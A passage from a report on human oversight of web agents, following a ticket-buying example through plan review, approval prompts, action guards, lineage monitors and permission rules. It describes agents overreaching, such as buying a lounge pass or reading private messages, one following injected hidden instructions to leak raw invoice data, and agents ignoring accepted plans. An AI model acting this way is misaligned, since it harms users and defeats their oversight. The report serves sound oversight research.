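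The agent should treat the date as unverified, take a fresh screenshot and read the booking summary. The screen is better evidence of what is selected than the log, but it isn't conclusive, because a faulty page can display a new value that the site's database never recorded (*EnvOS*, 2026). Reopening the basket before payment is a reasonable way to test whether the site has kept the date.

### How errors accumulate

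Buying the tickets might take twenty actions. If each action succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. At 95% reliability:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The chance of a flawless run drops below half at the fourteenth action. To complete twenty actions without an error 90% of the time, the agent would need about 99.5% reliability on each.

Using this figure as the chance of completing the purchase assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

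Failures often share a cause. Suppose a scaling fault ruins every click in 5% of tasks, and all other clicks succeed. The average reliability is still 95% per click, but 95% of the tasks succeed instead of 36%. Han's agent had a less extreme fault of this kind. The model sometimes added stray formatting codes to its replies, and the harness typed them into search boxes. Each reply became part of the model's next input, so the codes came back at every later step. Of the 13 affected runs that Han could score, 12 failed.

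Recovering from errors also makes a subtask more likely to succeed. If the agent repairs half of its failed actions before they do lasting harm, its effective reliability per action rises from 95% to 97.5%, and a twenty-action sequence succeeds about 60% of the time. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to select a "Quarter" period that was unavailable. It chose "Month" instead, entered the quarter's exact start and end dates, and got the right answer.

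Recovery is much harder once a wrong click has changed the page. Zhang and colleagues gave three open models false structure at the first step only, then accurate observations. The models recovered in 41% to 63% of tasks that needed a single action, but when they had followed the false structure in longer tasks, they recovered in at most 3%. These were small models on simple clicking exercises, so current leading agents may recover more often. Switching methods doesn't always work either. In *ClawBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 struggled with a scheduling calendar, switched to controlling it with scripts, and gave up after 47 turns without selecting a slot. Another run completed the task by clicking each date and typing the times.

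As on MiniWeb, agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. The baseline agents that Qiu and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 81.1% on tasks of up to five steps, but 37.15% on tasks of more than ten. Accumulated errors probably explain part of this drop, but longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways.

### Screens that change while the agent reasons

An agent can choose correctly and still fail because the page changes before it acts. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. They distinguish two timing errors. A stale action was valid when the agent chose it but became invalid when the screen changed. A premature observation is a screenshot taken before the page has finished responding to the previous action.

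Their system, NightWatch, released in November 2026, adds a small model that watches the screen at ten frames per second. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared, and ordinary software compares its probabilities with thresholds. The software can then intervene in three ways:

- It interrupts the agent's reasoning if a dialog, error or new page appears, and restarts the step from the current screen.
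- It voids a click just before execution if the target has moved, changed or disappeared.
- It wakes the agent once the page has settled, which replaces a fixed wait.

On 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks with the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash, NightWatch cut stale actions from 17.4% to 8.3% of steps and premature observations from 9.6% to 2.6%. Time spent outside the model's reasoning fell by 33%, but reasoning takes up most of the time on a task, so total time fell by only 8%. The success rate was 68.0% with NightWatch and 66.3% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

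Su and colleagues also ran 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, where pages change while the agent works. Success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with MiMo, a gain of about two tasks, but stayed at 34.7% with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. A separate implementation of the ordinary fixed wait scored 33.3%, so the baseline is uncertain by more than the gain. The evidence on timing is stronger. Without the ability to void clicks, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

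NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can reason, since each new decision is out of date by the time it is ready. It also detects only changes that the page displays. If Saturday the 12th sells out and the calendar greys out the date, NightWatch can void the click, but if the site doesn't update the calendar until checkout, the click goes through.

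## Agreeing on the goal and the plan

An agent can read the calendar correctly, click the date it intended and still buy tickets for the wrong day, because "next Saturday" can mean the coming Saturday or the one a week later. More accurate clicking doesn't prevent this mistake. The user knows which day they meant, and the agent has to find out before it pays.

### Goal, method and permission

Clarifying the goal means settling what the parent wants. The ticket request doesn't specify the date or the children's ages, which matter if the aquarium sets prices by age or lets toddlers in free. Choosing a method means deciding how to get the tickets, for example from the aquarium's official site or a reseller. Permitting the work means letting the agent go ahead.

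Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the difference between goal and method with a request to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is clear, but the agent might plan to search Amazon when the person knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger. An agent can often work out a sensible method by browsing, but it can't find out how old the children are that way.

The boundary can shift as the work goes on. If the reseller adds a fee that takes the total above $150, or sells only non-refundable tickets, the choice of seller affects what the parent gets. Users can also easily agree to more than they intended. A parent who accepts the plan "Buy four tickets for Saturday the 12th from the reseller" has confirmed a date, chosen a seller and permitted the work, perhaps while thinking only about giving permission.

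### Co-planning in Magentic-UI

In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator first judges whether the request is clear enough. If not, it asks a specific question, such as which Saturday the parent means. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, using a web search or a saved plan from a similar task if needed. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the person can add, delete or edit steps, have the system regenerate them, or comment in a message. The Orchestrator updates the plan after each round of changes for the person to review. The work starts only after the person presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".

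The first stage depends on the model noticing that something is unclear. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites evidence that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave gaps in a request unresolved. If the Orchestrator assumes the coming Saturday without asking, the parent can still catch the mistake in the plan, provided the plan is specific. "Select Saturday the 12th" reveals the assumption, while "Select next Saturday" only repeats the ambiguity. "Add two child tickets" also looks fine to a parent who hasn't thought about age bands.

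Magentic-UI's plans omit a lot of detail. The median plan had only two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, although some plans had up to nine.

Microsoft Research says that editing the plan takes effort upfront but can save the agent much time later and make success more likely. Mozannar and colleagues also expect that people who have seen the plan will need to watch the agent less closely while it works. This effort is worthwhile only if the plan is a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

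### Plans to read and plans to run

Mozannar and colleagues considered a quite different kind of plan, a Python program. A program can express loops, conditions and calculations exactly. Part of a ticket plan might look like this:

```
for slot in saturday_slots:
    total = min(family_ticket(slot), four_singles(slot)) + booking_fee
    if total < 150:
        buy(slot)
        break
```

In English, the same step might read "Buy a family ticket or four single tickets for Saturday, whichever is cheaper, for less than $150 including fees." Most parents would find the English easier to check, but it doesn't specify an entry time. The program goes through the slots in order and buys the first one that fits the budget. If that slot is at 9:00 and the children never leave the house before 10:00, the parent would have to be able to read code to correct the mistake.

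Magentic-UI uses English steps because they are easy to understand and edit, and Mozannar and colleagues accept that this makes plans less flexible. A user can write "if the family ticket is unavailable, buy four single tickets" in a step's details, but the model has to interpret the condition.

People sometimes want to specify a plan more precisely than a plain list allows. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants revising plans for a group of AI agents wrote instructions such as "split" and "connect", treating replanning more as specifying an algorithm than as giving general guidance.

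WAYPOINT keeps a single plan for the developer and the agent. The developer sees the scope, assumptions, main decisions and tests, and can expand other sections to see the detailed edits and commands for the agent. A label on each assumption shows whether the agent found evidence for it or merely asserted it. A ticket plan in this style could list "Both children are over three (unconfirmed)" above its steps, where the parent would probably notice it.

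### Dividing the steps and asking along the way

Agreeing on a plan can include agreeing on who does what. In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator decides which steps to hand to the person. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives the person more control over this division. It is a document editor for researchers, with an agent that runs on GPT-4o. The agent proposes several plans, the researcher picks one, and a switch on each step assigns it to the researcher or the agent. Work pauses at each of the researcher's steps. If an edit makes later steps incoherent, the system replaces them. The researcher can also run one step at a time, correct its output, and change the rest of the plan before continuing. A parent using such a system might keep "choose the entry time" and leave the form-filling to the agent.

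In a lab study of Cocoa, 16 researchers made 28 edits and 15 reassignments across 86 steps. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than a chat window with the same agent (median 4 out of 5, against 3), but their ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. Most gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more of the work for themselves, including strategic decisions and close reading. A short lab session may therefore understate how much of the work people want to do themselves.

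Other questions come up only once the agent has seen the site. Jia, He and colleagues (2025), in *ReInAgent*, built a phone agent that asks for information both before and during the task. It stores what it knows as a set of slots, each of which pairs a category k with a value v:

S = {(k₁, v₁), …, (kₙ, vₙ)}

For the aquarium tickets, the slots might start as (adults, 2), (children, 2), (price limit, $150), (date, unknown) and (ages, unknown).

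1. Before acting, the agent asks the person for the unknown values. It then rewrites the request with the answers and splits it into subtasks.
2. If a page calls for a choice that no slot covers, such as an entry time, the agent adds a slot and asks about it.
3. If a page conflicts with a slot, for example because the cheapest total is $160, the agent explains the conflict and asks for a new value. It deletes the old value and updates the request and the remaining subtasks.

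In 90 runs on shopping, food delivery, flight and hotel apps, ReInAgent completed 82% of its tasks. Mobile-Agent-v2, an earlier agent that doesn't consult the person, completed 57% with the same background knowledge of the apps. Jia and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with missing or conflicting details, so the gap shows how much asking helps when a request needs clarification, but not how often ordinary requests need it. ReInAgent also missed 9 of 41 conflicts. If it missed the conflict between $150 and $160, it could overspend without letting the parent decide.

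### What people edited and wanted to be asked

Mozannar and colleagues observed and interviewed 12 people in hour-long sessions with Magentic-UI. All were somewhat familiar with agents, but none had used this one. The participants ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out what a family with children aged two and five would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

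Participants often edited the plan before the agent started, and seven mentioned doing so to add personal preferences. Five found the plans wordy or said that single steps contained several ideas. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a request left details unspecified. One participant looking for restaurant recommendations would have welcomed basic questions about their budget and whether they were vegan. Two preferred to get several questions at once. Three thought it excessive to have to approve a new plan right after requesting the change themselves.

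Three participants reported that the agent didn't adopt their changes to the plan, though four said that it followed plans faithfully. Ten tried to change something while the agent was working, with mixed success, and one of them felt that it had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". The Orchestrator rewrites the plan in response to an edit, so a change could get lost in the rewriting as well as during the work. A person who accepts the updated plan without rereading it wouldn't know if the rewriting had dropped their change.

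Two mistakes in the aquarium task show that an agent can get the goal and the method wrong separately. While looking up prices, the agent assumed that one participant didn't live in Washington State. It needed to ask where the family lived, because a parent would hardly think to mention it and a plan written before the agent had seen the price list probably wouldn't include it. Another participant noticed that the agent was using a poor method, taking prices from an unofficial site, but decided to trust the result anyway.

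The study didn't include a comparison group that worked without co-planning, so it can't show whether the edits improved the results. Mozannar and colleagues' figures on the benefits of feedback come from a separate experiment with simulated users.

### Does editing a plan make trust well founded?

Trust in a plan is well founded if the person trusts plans that will work and distrusts plans that won't. There is a natural argument that co-planning should produce it:

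1. People read the plan before they accept it.
2. People who read the plan can spot its faults.
3. The agent follows the plan they accepted.
4. Therefore, people who review and edit a plan will trust it when they should and distrust it when they shouldn't.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that an agent will get a sound result if it follows a sound plan. But an agent can have a sound plan and still get the wrong result, for example by missing the right date in a calendar.

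He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested the conclusion with 248 people. They expected that editing a plan would resemble debugging and make people more critical of it. Participants did six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, setting an alarm and booking flights. The tasks ran in a simulated environment in which the agent called ready-made functions instead of operating websites. The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared. Three of its six initial plans had faults.

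He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan, another could supervise the execution by correcting or replacing individual actions, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The researchers scored each final plan from 1 to 5 and counted trust in a plan as well founded if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. For trust in the execution, they compared the participant's answer with whether the result was correct.

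| What participants could do | Plan quality (1–5) | Correct results | Well-founded trust in the plan | Well-founded trust in the execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% | 51% | 66% |
| Supervise the execution | 3.8 | 53% | 50% | 65% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% | 50% | 64% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% | 50% | 65% |

The last column leaves out cases in which editing had lowered the plan's quality.

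The paper gives means and significance tests but no standardized effect sizes, so those here are estimates, calculated by dividing the differences in means by the overall standard deviation across participants. Editing the plan changed well-founded trust in it by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Editing lowered the rate of correct results by about 0.4 standard deviations when nobody supervised the execution and raised it by about 0.2 when the participant did, but had no significant overall effect on results. Plan quality fell by nearly 0.2 points on the five-point scale, a statistically significant drop.

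The 50% figure for trust in the plan is what a participant would have scored by trusting every original plan, since half of them were sound. Among participants who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one. Being able to edit made little difference. On the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, only 7% to 27% of participants with the editor ended with well-founded trust.

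Most participants engaged with the plans. Of the 121 who could edit them, 104 changed at least one plan, although one participant admitted that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The second premise seems weaker. In the currency task, for example, the plan put two transactions into a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the second transaction. The plan mentioned everything the person had requested, so to see the problem, participants had to remember from the tutorial how the agent would turn each step into an action.

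Even when the plan had the top rating, the agent produced the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases. Nearly half of these errors involved a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount. Almost as many occurred because the agent couldn't produce a valid action, a problem that should be much less common with newer models.

The scoring overstates how often participants misplaced their trust. The credit card plan scored only 3, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time with no human help. Participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Those who said yes would usually have been right, but the scoring counted their trust as misplaced. The execution measure avoids this problem because it uses the actual result, and involvement didn't improve that measure either.

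### Repairing poor plans

User involvement repaired some poor plans, but it didn't make trust better founded. In the currency task, nobody without the plan editor got the correct result. Among people who had it, 10% succeeded when execution was automatic and 13% when they could also supervise it. Supervision helped in the travel task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. It raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could.

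This is a good but limited reason to let people edit plans, because editing helped poor plans but also damaged correct ones. In the alarm task, it reduced correct results from 95% to 75% without supervision and from 89% to 82% with supervision. Participants trusted good and poor plans about equally, so they had little basis for deciding which to leave alone. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning. Editing was also mentally demanding and frustrating, and it made people less confident in the plan, but their lower confidence did not help them tell good plans from bad ones.

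A parent would be in a somewhat better position than these participants, because they know their own family and can correct a wrong date or add a missing age without understanding how the agent works. They would find it harder to spot faults in how the agent will carry out the plan. The participants in He and colleagues' study also couldn't return to the plan once execution had started, whereas Magentic-UI and Cocoa both allow this.

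### Evidence from newer agents

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with a newer model. The closest later test is the WAYPOINT study, which used coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in WAYPOINT and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Both let developers revise the plan, so the experiment compares two ways of reviewing a plan and doesn't test editing against no editing.

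With WAYPOINT, developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes on review and revision, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary mode. They also trusted the planning tool more (3.81 against 3.25 out of 5) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own (3.88 against 3.38). Their scores on a comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly, but a three-question quiz could easily miss a modest improvement.

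Felder and colleagues then had agents implement all 32 accepted plans and checked whether they followed the requests that developers had added during review. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests from WAYPOINT plans and 11 of 18 from ordinary ones. Most of the missed requests in the ordinary plans concerned tests or final verification. The two sets of requests differed in size and content, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the format's effect, but the missed requests do show that agents don't always follow a plan that developers have accepted.

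The developers' higher trust in WAYPOINT may therefore have been deserved, but they never saw the finished code, so they couldn't have based that trust on how well the agent followed their requests. All 32 implementations also passed every test of the requested features, so the study can't show whether WAYPOINT would have helped developers recognize a plan that was going to fail.

*From Plan to Action* (2026) examined the third premise on a larger scale by adding, removing and reordering parts of a coding agent's plan. Felder and colleagues report that agents frequently departed from their plans across 16,991 recorded runs. Suitable plans improved results, but poor ones led to worse results than having no plan. A bad step that a person adds to a workable plan may therefore do more harm if the agent follows it than if the agent ignores it.

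Newer evidence also counts against the first premise. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before building WAYPOINT, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing quickly through review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. That can be a sensible way to save time on code in a repository, but it is much riskier when buying non-refundable tickets.

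Trust can also grow while people check less. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, participants' average trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, but the first figure measures their trust in language models generally and the second their trust in this system, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Many participants also checked intermediate results less in the second half of the session. That decline is more worrying for the parent, who might study the plan carefully at the start and then barely glance at the date when the agent reaches the checkout.

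## Approving what the agent may do

An approval is permission given in advance, but even when a person clearly says "yes", it is often less clear what they have agreed to. For example, a parent who approves "Pay $138?" may be thinking only of the price, but the payment also commits the family to the seller's refund terms.

### What a person can approve

The object of an approval can take several forms:

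- A single action, such as the click on "Pay now". The parent knows exactly what the agent will do next, though perhaps not what the click will set off.
- A whole plan, such as "buy four tickets for Saturday the 12th from the reseller". One decision covers dozens of actions, most of which the parent will never see.
- A standing policy, such as "always ask before spending money". It applies to actions that nobody has proposed yet, possibly on sites the parent has never visited.
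- A consequence, such as "this site will hold your card number". The parent agrees to an outcome, whichever clicks lead to it.

An agent can share sensitive information before it reaches the step that seems decisive. OpenAI's developers' guide to computer use says that typing sensitive information into a form counts as transmitting it. Web pages can send text to the site while it is still being typed, so a parent who first learns at "Pay now" that the agent is using a card may be too late to keep the number from the seller.

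Some systems also ask people to approve websites. In Mozannar and colleagues' Magentic-UI, users can list the sites the browser agent may visit, and the agent needs explicit approval to visit any others. The list doesn't limit what the agent does on an approved site. For example, allowing an aquarium's site allows its payment page as well as the page with its opening hours.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems, 59 papers and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the systems asked for approval during the work, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write policies. Wang and colleagues judge that approval during the work gives strong security but demands a lot of the user, since one coding request can trigger dozens of prompts. Boundaries demand less but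 tend to widen, because each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent may do and the systems have no principled way to narrow it again.

They also take the wide use of human approval as evidence that it is reliable. This argument seems weak, since companies may favour prompts simply because they are cheap to build and leave the user responsible. In two later experiments, people approved between a quarter and two thirds of the requests they had reason to refuse, depending on the design.

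### Magentic-UI's action guard

An agent that asked about every scroll would bury the one request that matters, so the software has to select. Chen and colleagues argue that payments, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and outgoing messages don't all need the same oversight, but that designers should explicitly assign some form of it to each. Magentic-UI makes the selection with a component called the action guard:

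1. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", clicking a button is "maybe", and scrolling is "never".
2. When the agent proposes an action, the software looks up its label. It runs "never" actions immediately, and it holds "always" actions until the person approves or refuses.
3. It passes "maybe" actions to a judge, a language model with its own instructions, which decides whether the person has to approve.

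Adding tickets to the basket and paying for them are both button clicks, so the developers' system labels both "maybe". The judge, a language model, should let "Add to basket" through, because the parent can empty the basket again, and should hold "Pay now". The labels are the same for both clicks, so protecting the family's money in this errand depends on how the model reads the page.

A purchase is easy to recognise when the button is labelled "Pay now". It is harder to recognise on a site with a saved card, where a button marked "Continue" may complete the purchase. The guard can also request approval when it is hardly needed. For example, uploading a photo for an annual pass always triggers a request, even if the site lets the parent delete the photo a minute later.

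*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well a language model sorts actions by their effects. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 120 software tools by what they can do, such as spend, send or delete, and the study then simulated a rule forbidding each category. The model let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and it stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%. The remaining misses were tools that the model had mislabeled with high confidence.

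Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, and the model saw only each tool's general description. A judge that sees the actual click may well do better. But when the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, so a parent couldn't rely on it to treat the same button the same way every time.

### Approval in current products

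OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an early browser agent, sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they were to reverse, and required explicit confirmation before a purchase. In 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence". The 2026 documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft is more specific, and the companies no longer agree about payments. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's developer guide, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and Microsoft's preview documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents.

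| Company | Payment | Other actions that need a person | Who gets the request | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user confirms | Sending data, destructive changes, anything hard to reverse | Whoever the developer's application asks | The developer decides |
| Anthropic | Claude may not pay | Entering sensitive information, granting authorizations, changing permission settings | The user | Claude waits |
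| Google | The user takes over | Sending messages, submitting forms, changing data, scheduling events | The user | At a sign-in page in a remote browser, the task stops until the user takes over |
| Microsoft | The model decides whether to ask | Anything for which the model wants confirmation or information | A reviewer, by email or in an activity panel | The run stays paused, then stops at a time limit |

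A family using Claude in Chrome would therefore have to make the payment themselves, but they might not see any approval requests before then. The newer side panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve". In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Wang and colleagues found no production system that based its decisions on the user's request in this way, so their survey is out of date on this point.

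Anthropic tested these defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack the agent. With the classifier and other safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These tests don't measure how often the classifier stops an agent that oversteps without being attacked, for instance by adding a $12 souvenir guide to the basket.

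Users can also choose to approve each action or skip approvals. Anthropic says that in the second mode Claude never pauses to ask, which seems to contradict its list of actions that need explicit permission in every mode.

Google asks users to take over to complete a transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. However, it says only that Gemini "may ask" them to take over and "aims to ask" for confirmation. On the same help page, Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. Google's Gemini Spark agent adds a higher-level approval by asking before every task that involves browsing.

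Copilot Studio, by contrast, generally sends the request to the person who built the computer-use tool, who may not be the person who wants the result. If an employee uses a company agent to book an aquarium outing, the colleague who built the agent may get an email and have to type "Yes" or "No", possibly without knowing which Saturday the team chose. Microsoft advises reviewers never to put passwords or card numbers in a reply, because the organisation may store it.

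Microsoft tells customers not to rely on approval requests as a fail-safe, because the requests depend on the behaviour of an AI model and can fail to appear when someone would want one. An unanswered request is never treated as permission, which is safe, but stopping to wait can make the task fail. For example, a site may hold the last four Saturday tickets for ten minutes, and the hold may expire before the reviewer reads the email after lunch.

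### Does approving a plan authorise every action in it?

When a person accepts a plan in Magentic-UI or in the older version of Claude's side panel, one might conclude that they have authorised everything the agent then does to carry it out. For that to follow, four premises have to hold:

1. The plan names the consequences of carrying it out.
2. The person understands those consequences.
3. The agent's actions match the plan.
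4. Conditions have not changed since the person agreed.

The first premise fails in ordinary cases. "Buy four tickets for Saturday the 12th" mentions a purchase, but not that the tickets are non-refundable or that the seller will keep the card number. An agent that hasn't yet seen the checkout page can't include these facts. If it adds them later and asks again, the later approval is the one that counts.

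People may not understand a consequence even when they are told about it. Most parents understand "non-refundable", but fewer would know what they give away by letting a ticket site connect to their email account. People can also read a flawed plan and trust it anyway, as most participants did in the study by He and colleagues.

The third premise depends partly on the agent's obedience. Anthropic promises that Claude will not depart from an accepted plan without asking. Even with an accepted plan, Claude asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information, so Anthropic evidently treats the plan as permission only for routine work.

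Each action can also match the plan while the sequence as a whole does something the person ruled out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks innocent. The request is wrong only because the agent put raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

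On the fourth premise, conditions can change after an action is approved. OpenAI's sample program for developers checks whether a click is allowed, then checks again immediately before clicking, because the page may have changed in between. If the button has moved, the program doesn't click. It wouldn't catch a total that had risen from $138 to $149 while the button stayed the same, unless the developer included the total in the check. Hossain and colleagues recommend something close to that, tying each approval to the exact tool, item and recipient and checking again if any of them changes.

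All four premises can hold at once, as when a parent approves "pay the aquarium $138 now for four non-refundable tickets on Saturday the 12th, without saving the card". But a plan that specific is nearly the same as a single action with its consequences spelled out. A looser plan gives the agent good authority for steps the parent could foresee and undo, such as opening pages and filling the basket, but poor authority for the payment.

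### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen around the outcome instead of the next step. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact tool, file and recipient, and the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones. In the invoice case, the description of that effect begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The screen links to the recorded events that support this description, and the user judges whether the restriction has been broken.

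The test of the screen included 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, and in half of them the agent's request violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
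| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Compared with a complete log, the new screen, which organised the information around the consequence, was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The 95% credible interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the new screen may have made no difference. Decisions were about five seconds faster, and this result is a little more certain.

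With the new screen, people took twice as long over each decision as with a short prompt, found the work more demanding, and refused more legitimate requests. They still approved about one unsafe request in four. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the log and the new screen did equally badly, each with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. A single sentence may be too short for such cases.

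For the aquarium tickets, the equivalent statement might read "Paying will buy four non-refundable tickets and leave your card number with the reseller." Somebody or something has to establish that this is true. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a monitor records what the agent's tools actually do, and never relies on the agent's own description. It tracks the ancestry, or lineage, of every file. If the agent makes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then the lineage L of the new file includes the lineage of all the inputs:

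L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The rule is deliberately cautious and keeps an input's ancestry even if the agent copied nothing sensitive from it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the projected effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". If evidence is missing, it returns "unknown" rather than "allowed".

The monitor can also block actions by itself. In tests of two small models, with 120 attack runs each, blocking violations and unknowns reduced the number of runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 7 for Qwen3-8B. With blocking, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The reductions are much larger than any the approval screens achieved, which is a good reason to let software decide the cases it can and leave the rest to people.

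Without the comparison with the user's own restriction, the monitor's detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 38%, and its false alarms rose from 4% to 12.5% of legitimate cases. This matters for guards like Magentic-UI's, because information about which actions are generally irreversible doesn't show what this particular family has ruled out.

Browser agents would probably be harder to monitor than the file and email tools in these tests. The monitor needs a complete record of effects, and a record of a click on a ticket site, for example, doesn't show what the site then did with the card number. When part of the record was missing in the tests and the monitor blocked every unknown, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%.

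### Rules written in advance

A standing policy is meant to reduce interruptions, because the person decides once and the software applies the decision. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other 7 were overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

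One group approved or refused all 18 actions. In the second, a model reviewed the actions beforehand and sent the person only 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The rules gave the weakest protection. People who approved every action blocked 60% of the overreach, and people with model review blocked 54%, but people who set their own rules blocked only 40%. After adjustment, the rules group was 20.1 points below the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points below the model review group, but this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did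 not reliably save time once setup was included.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide later. They then approved 67% of the overreach that came up, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under the rules.

It is unclear why they approved so much, because the experiment compared complete designs that differed in several ways. The strictest participants had chosen "never", so their refusals don't appear among the prompts. That would raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel that some screening has already happened. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

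"Overreach" is a slightly unfair label for some of the actions. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the tasks but would be welcome to many travellers. A person who approves an extra like that is widening the task, as they are entitled to do. Without the phone call, the approval rates are still 61% with rules and 32% when every action needs approval, so the difference doesn't depend on the call.

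Participants also contradicted their own stated preferences. Before the simulated day began, they said what the assistant should do in a set of example cases. Under the "ask" rules, they were later asked about 56 cases of overreach that matched an example to which the same person had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them.

Approvals are therefore a poor guide to what someone wants in general. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may only reflect fatigue. It also recommends that systems distinguish a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. For example, a "Deny" button doesn't record whether a parent who refuses to pay a reseller $148 wants the agent to correct the number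 of tickets or never wants to deal with that reseller.

Yan's four categories were broad, and narrower rules might work better. Under "Ask before spending money", the agent has to check with the parent at the aquarium's checkout, whereas "Allow up to $150 on the aquarium's own site, and never pay a reseller" lets the parent decide beforehand. Yan suggests that the software could propose such rules from past decisions and ask the person to confirm them, which would also address Salerno and colleagues' objection. Rules like these carry a risk, though, because the "never" rules in the experiment blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

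### Preventing problems and correcting them

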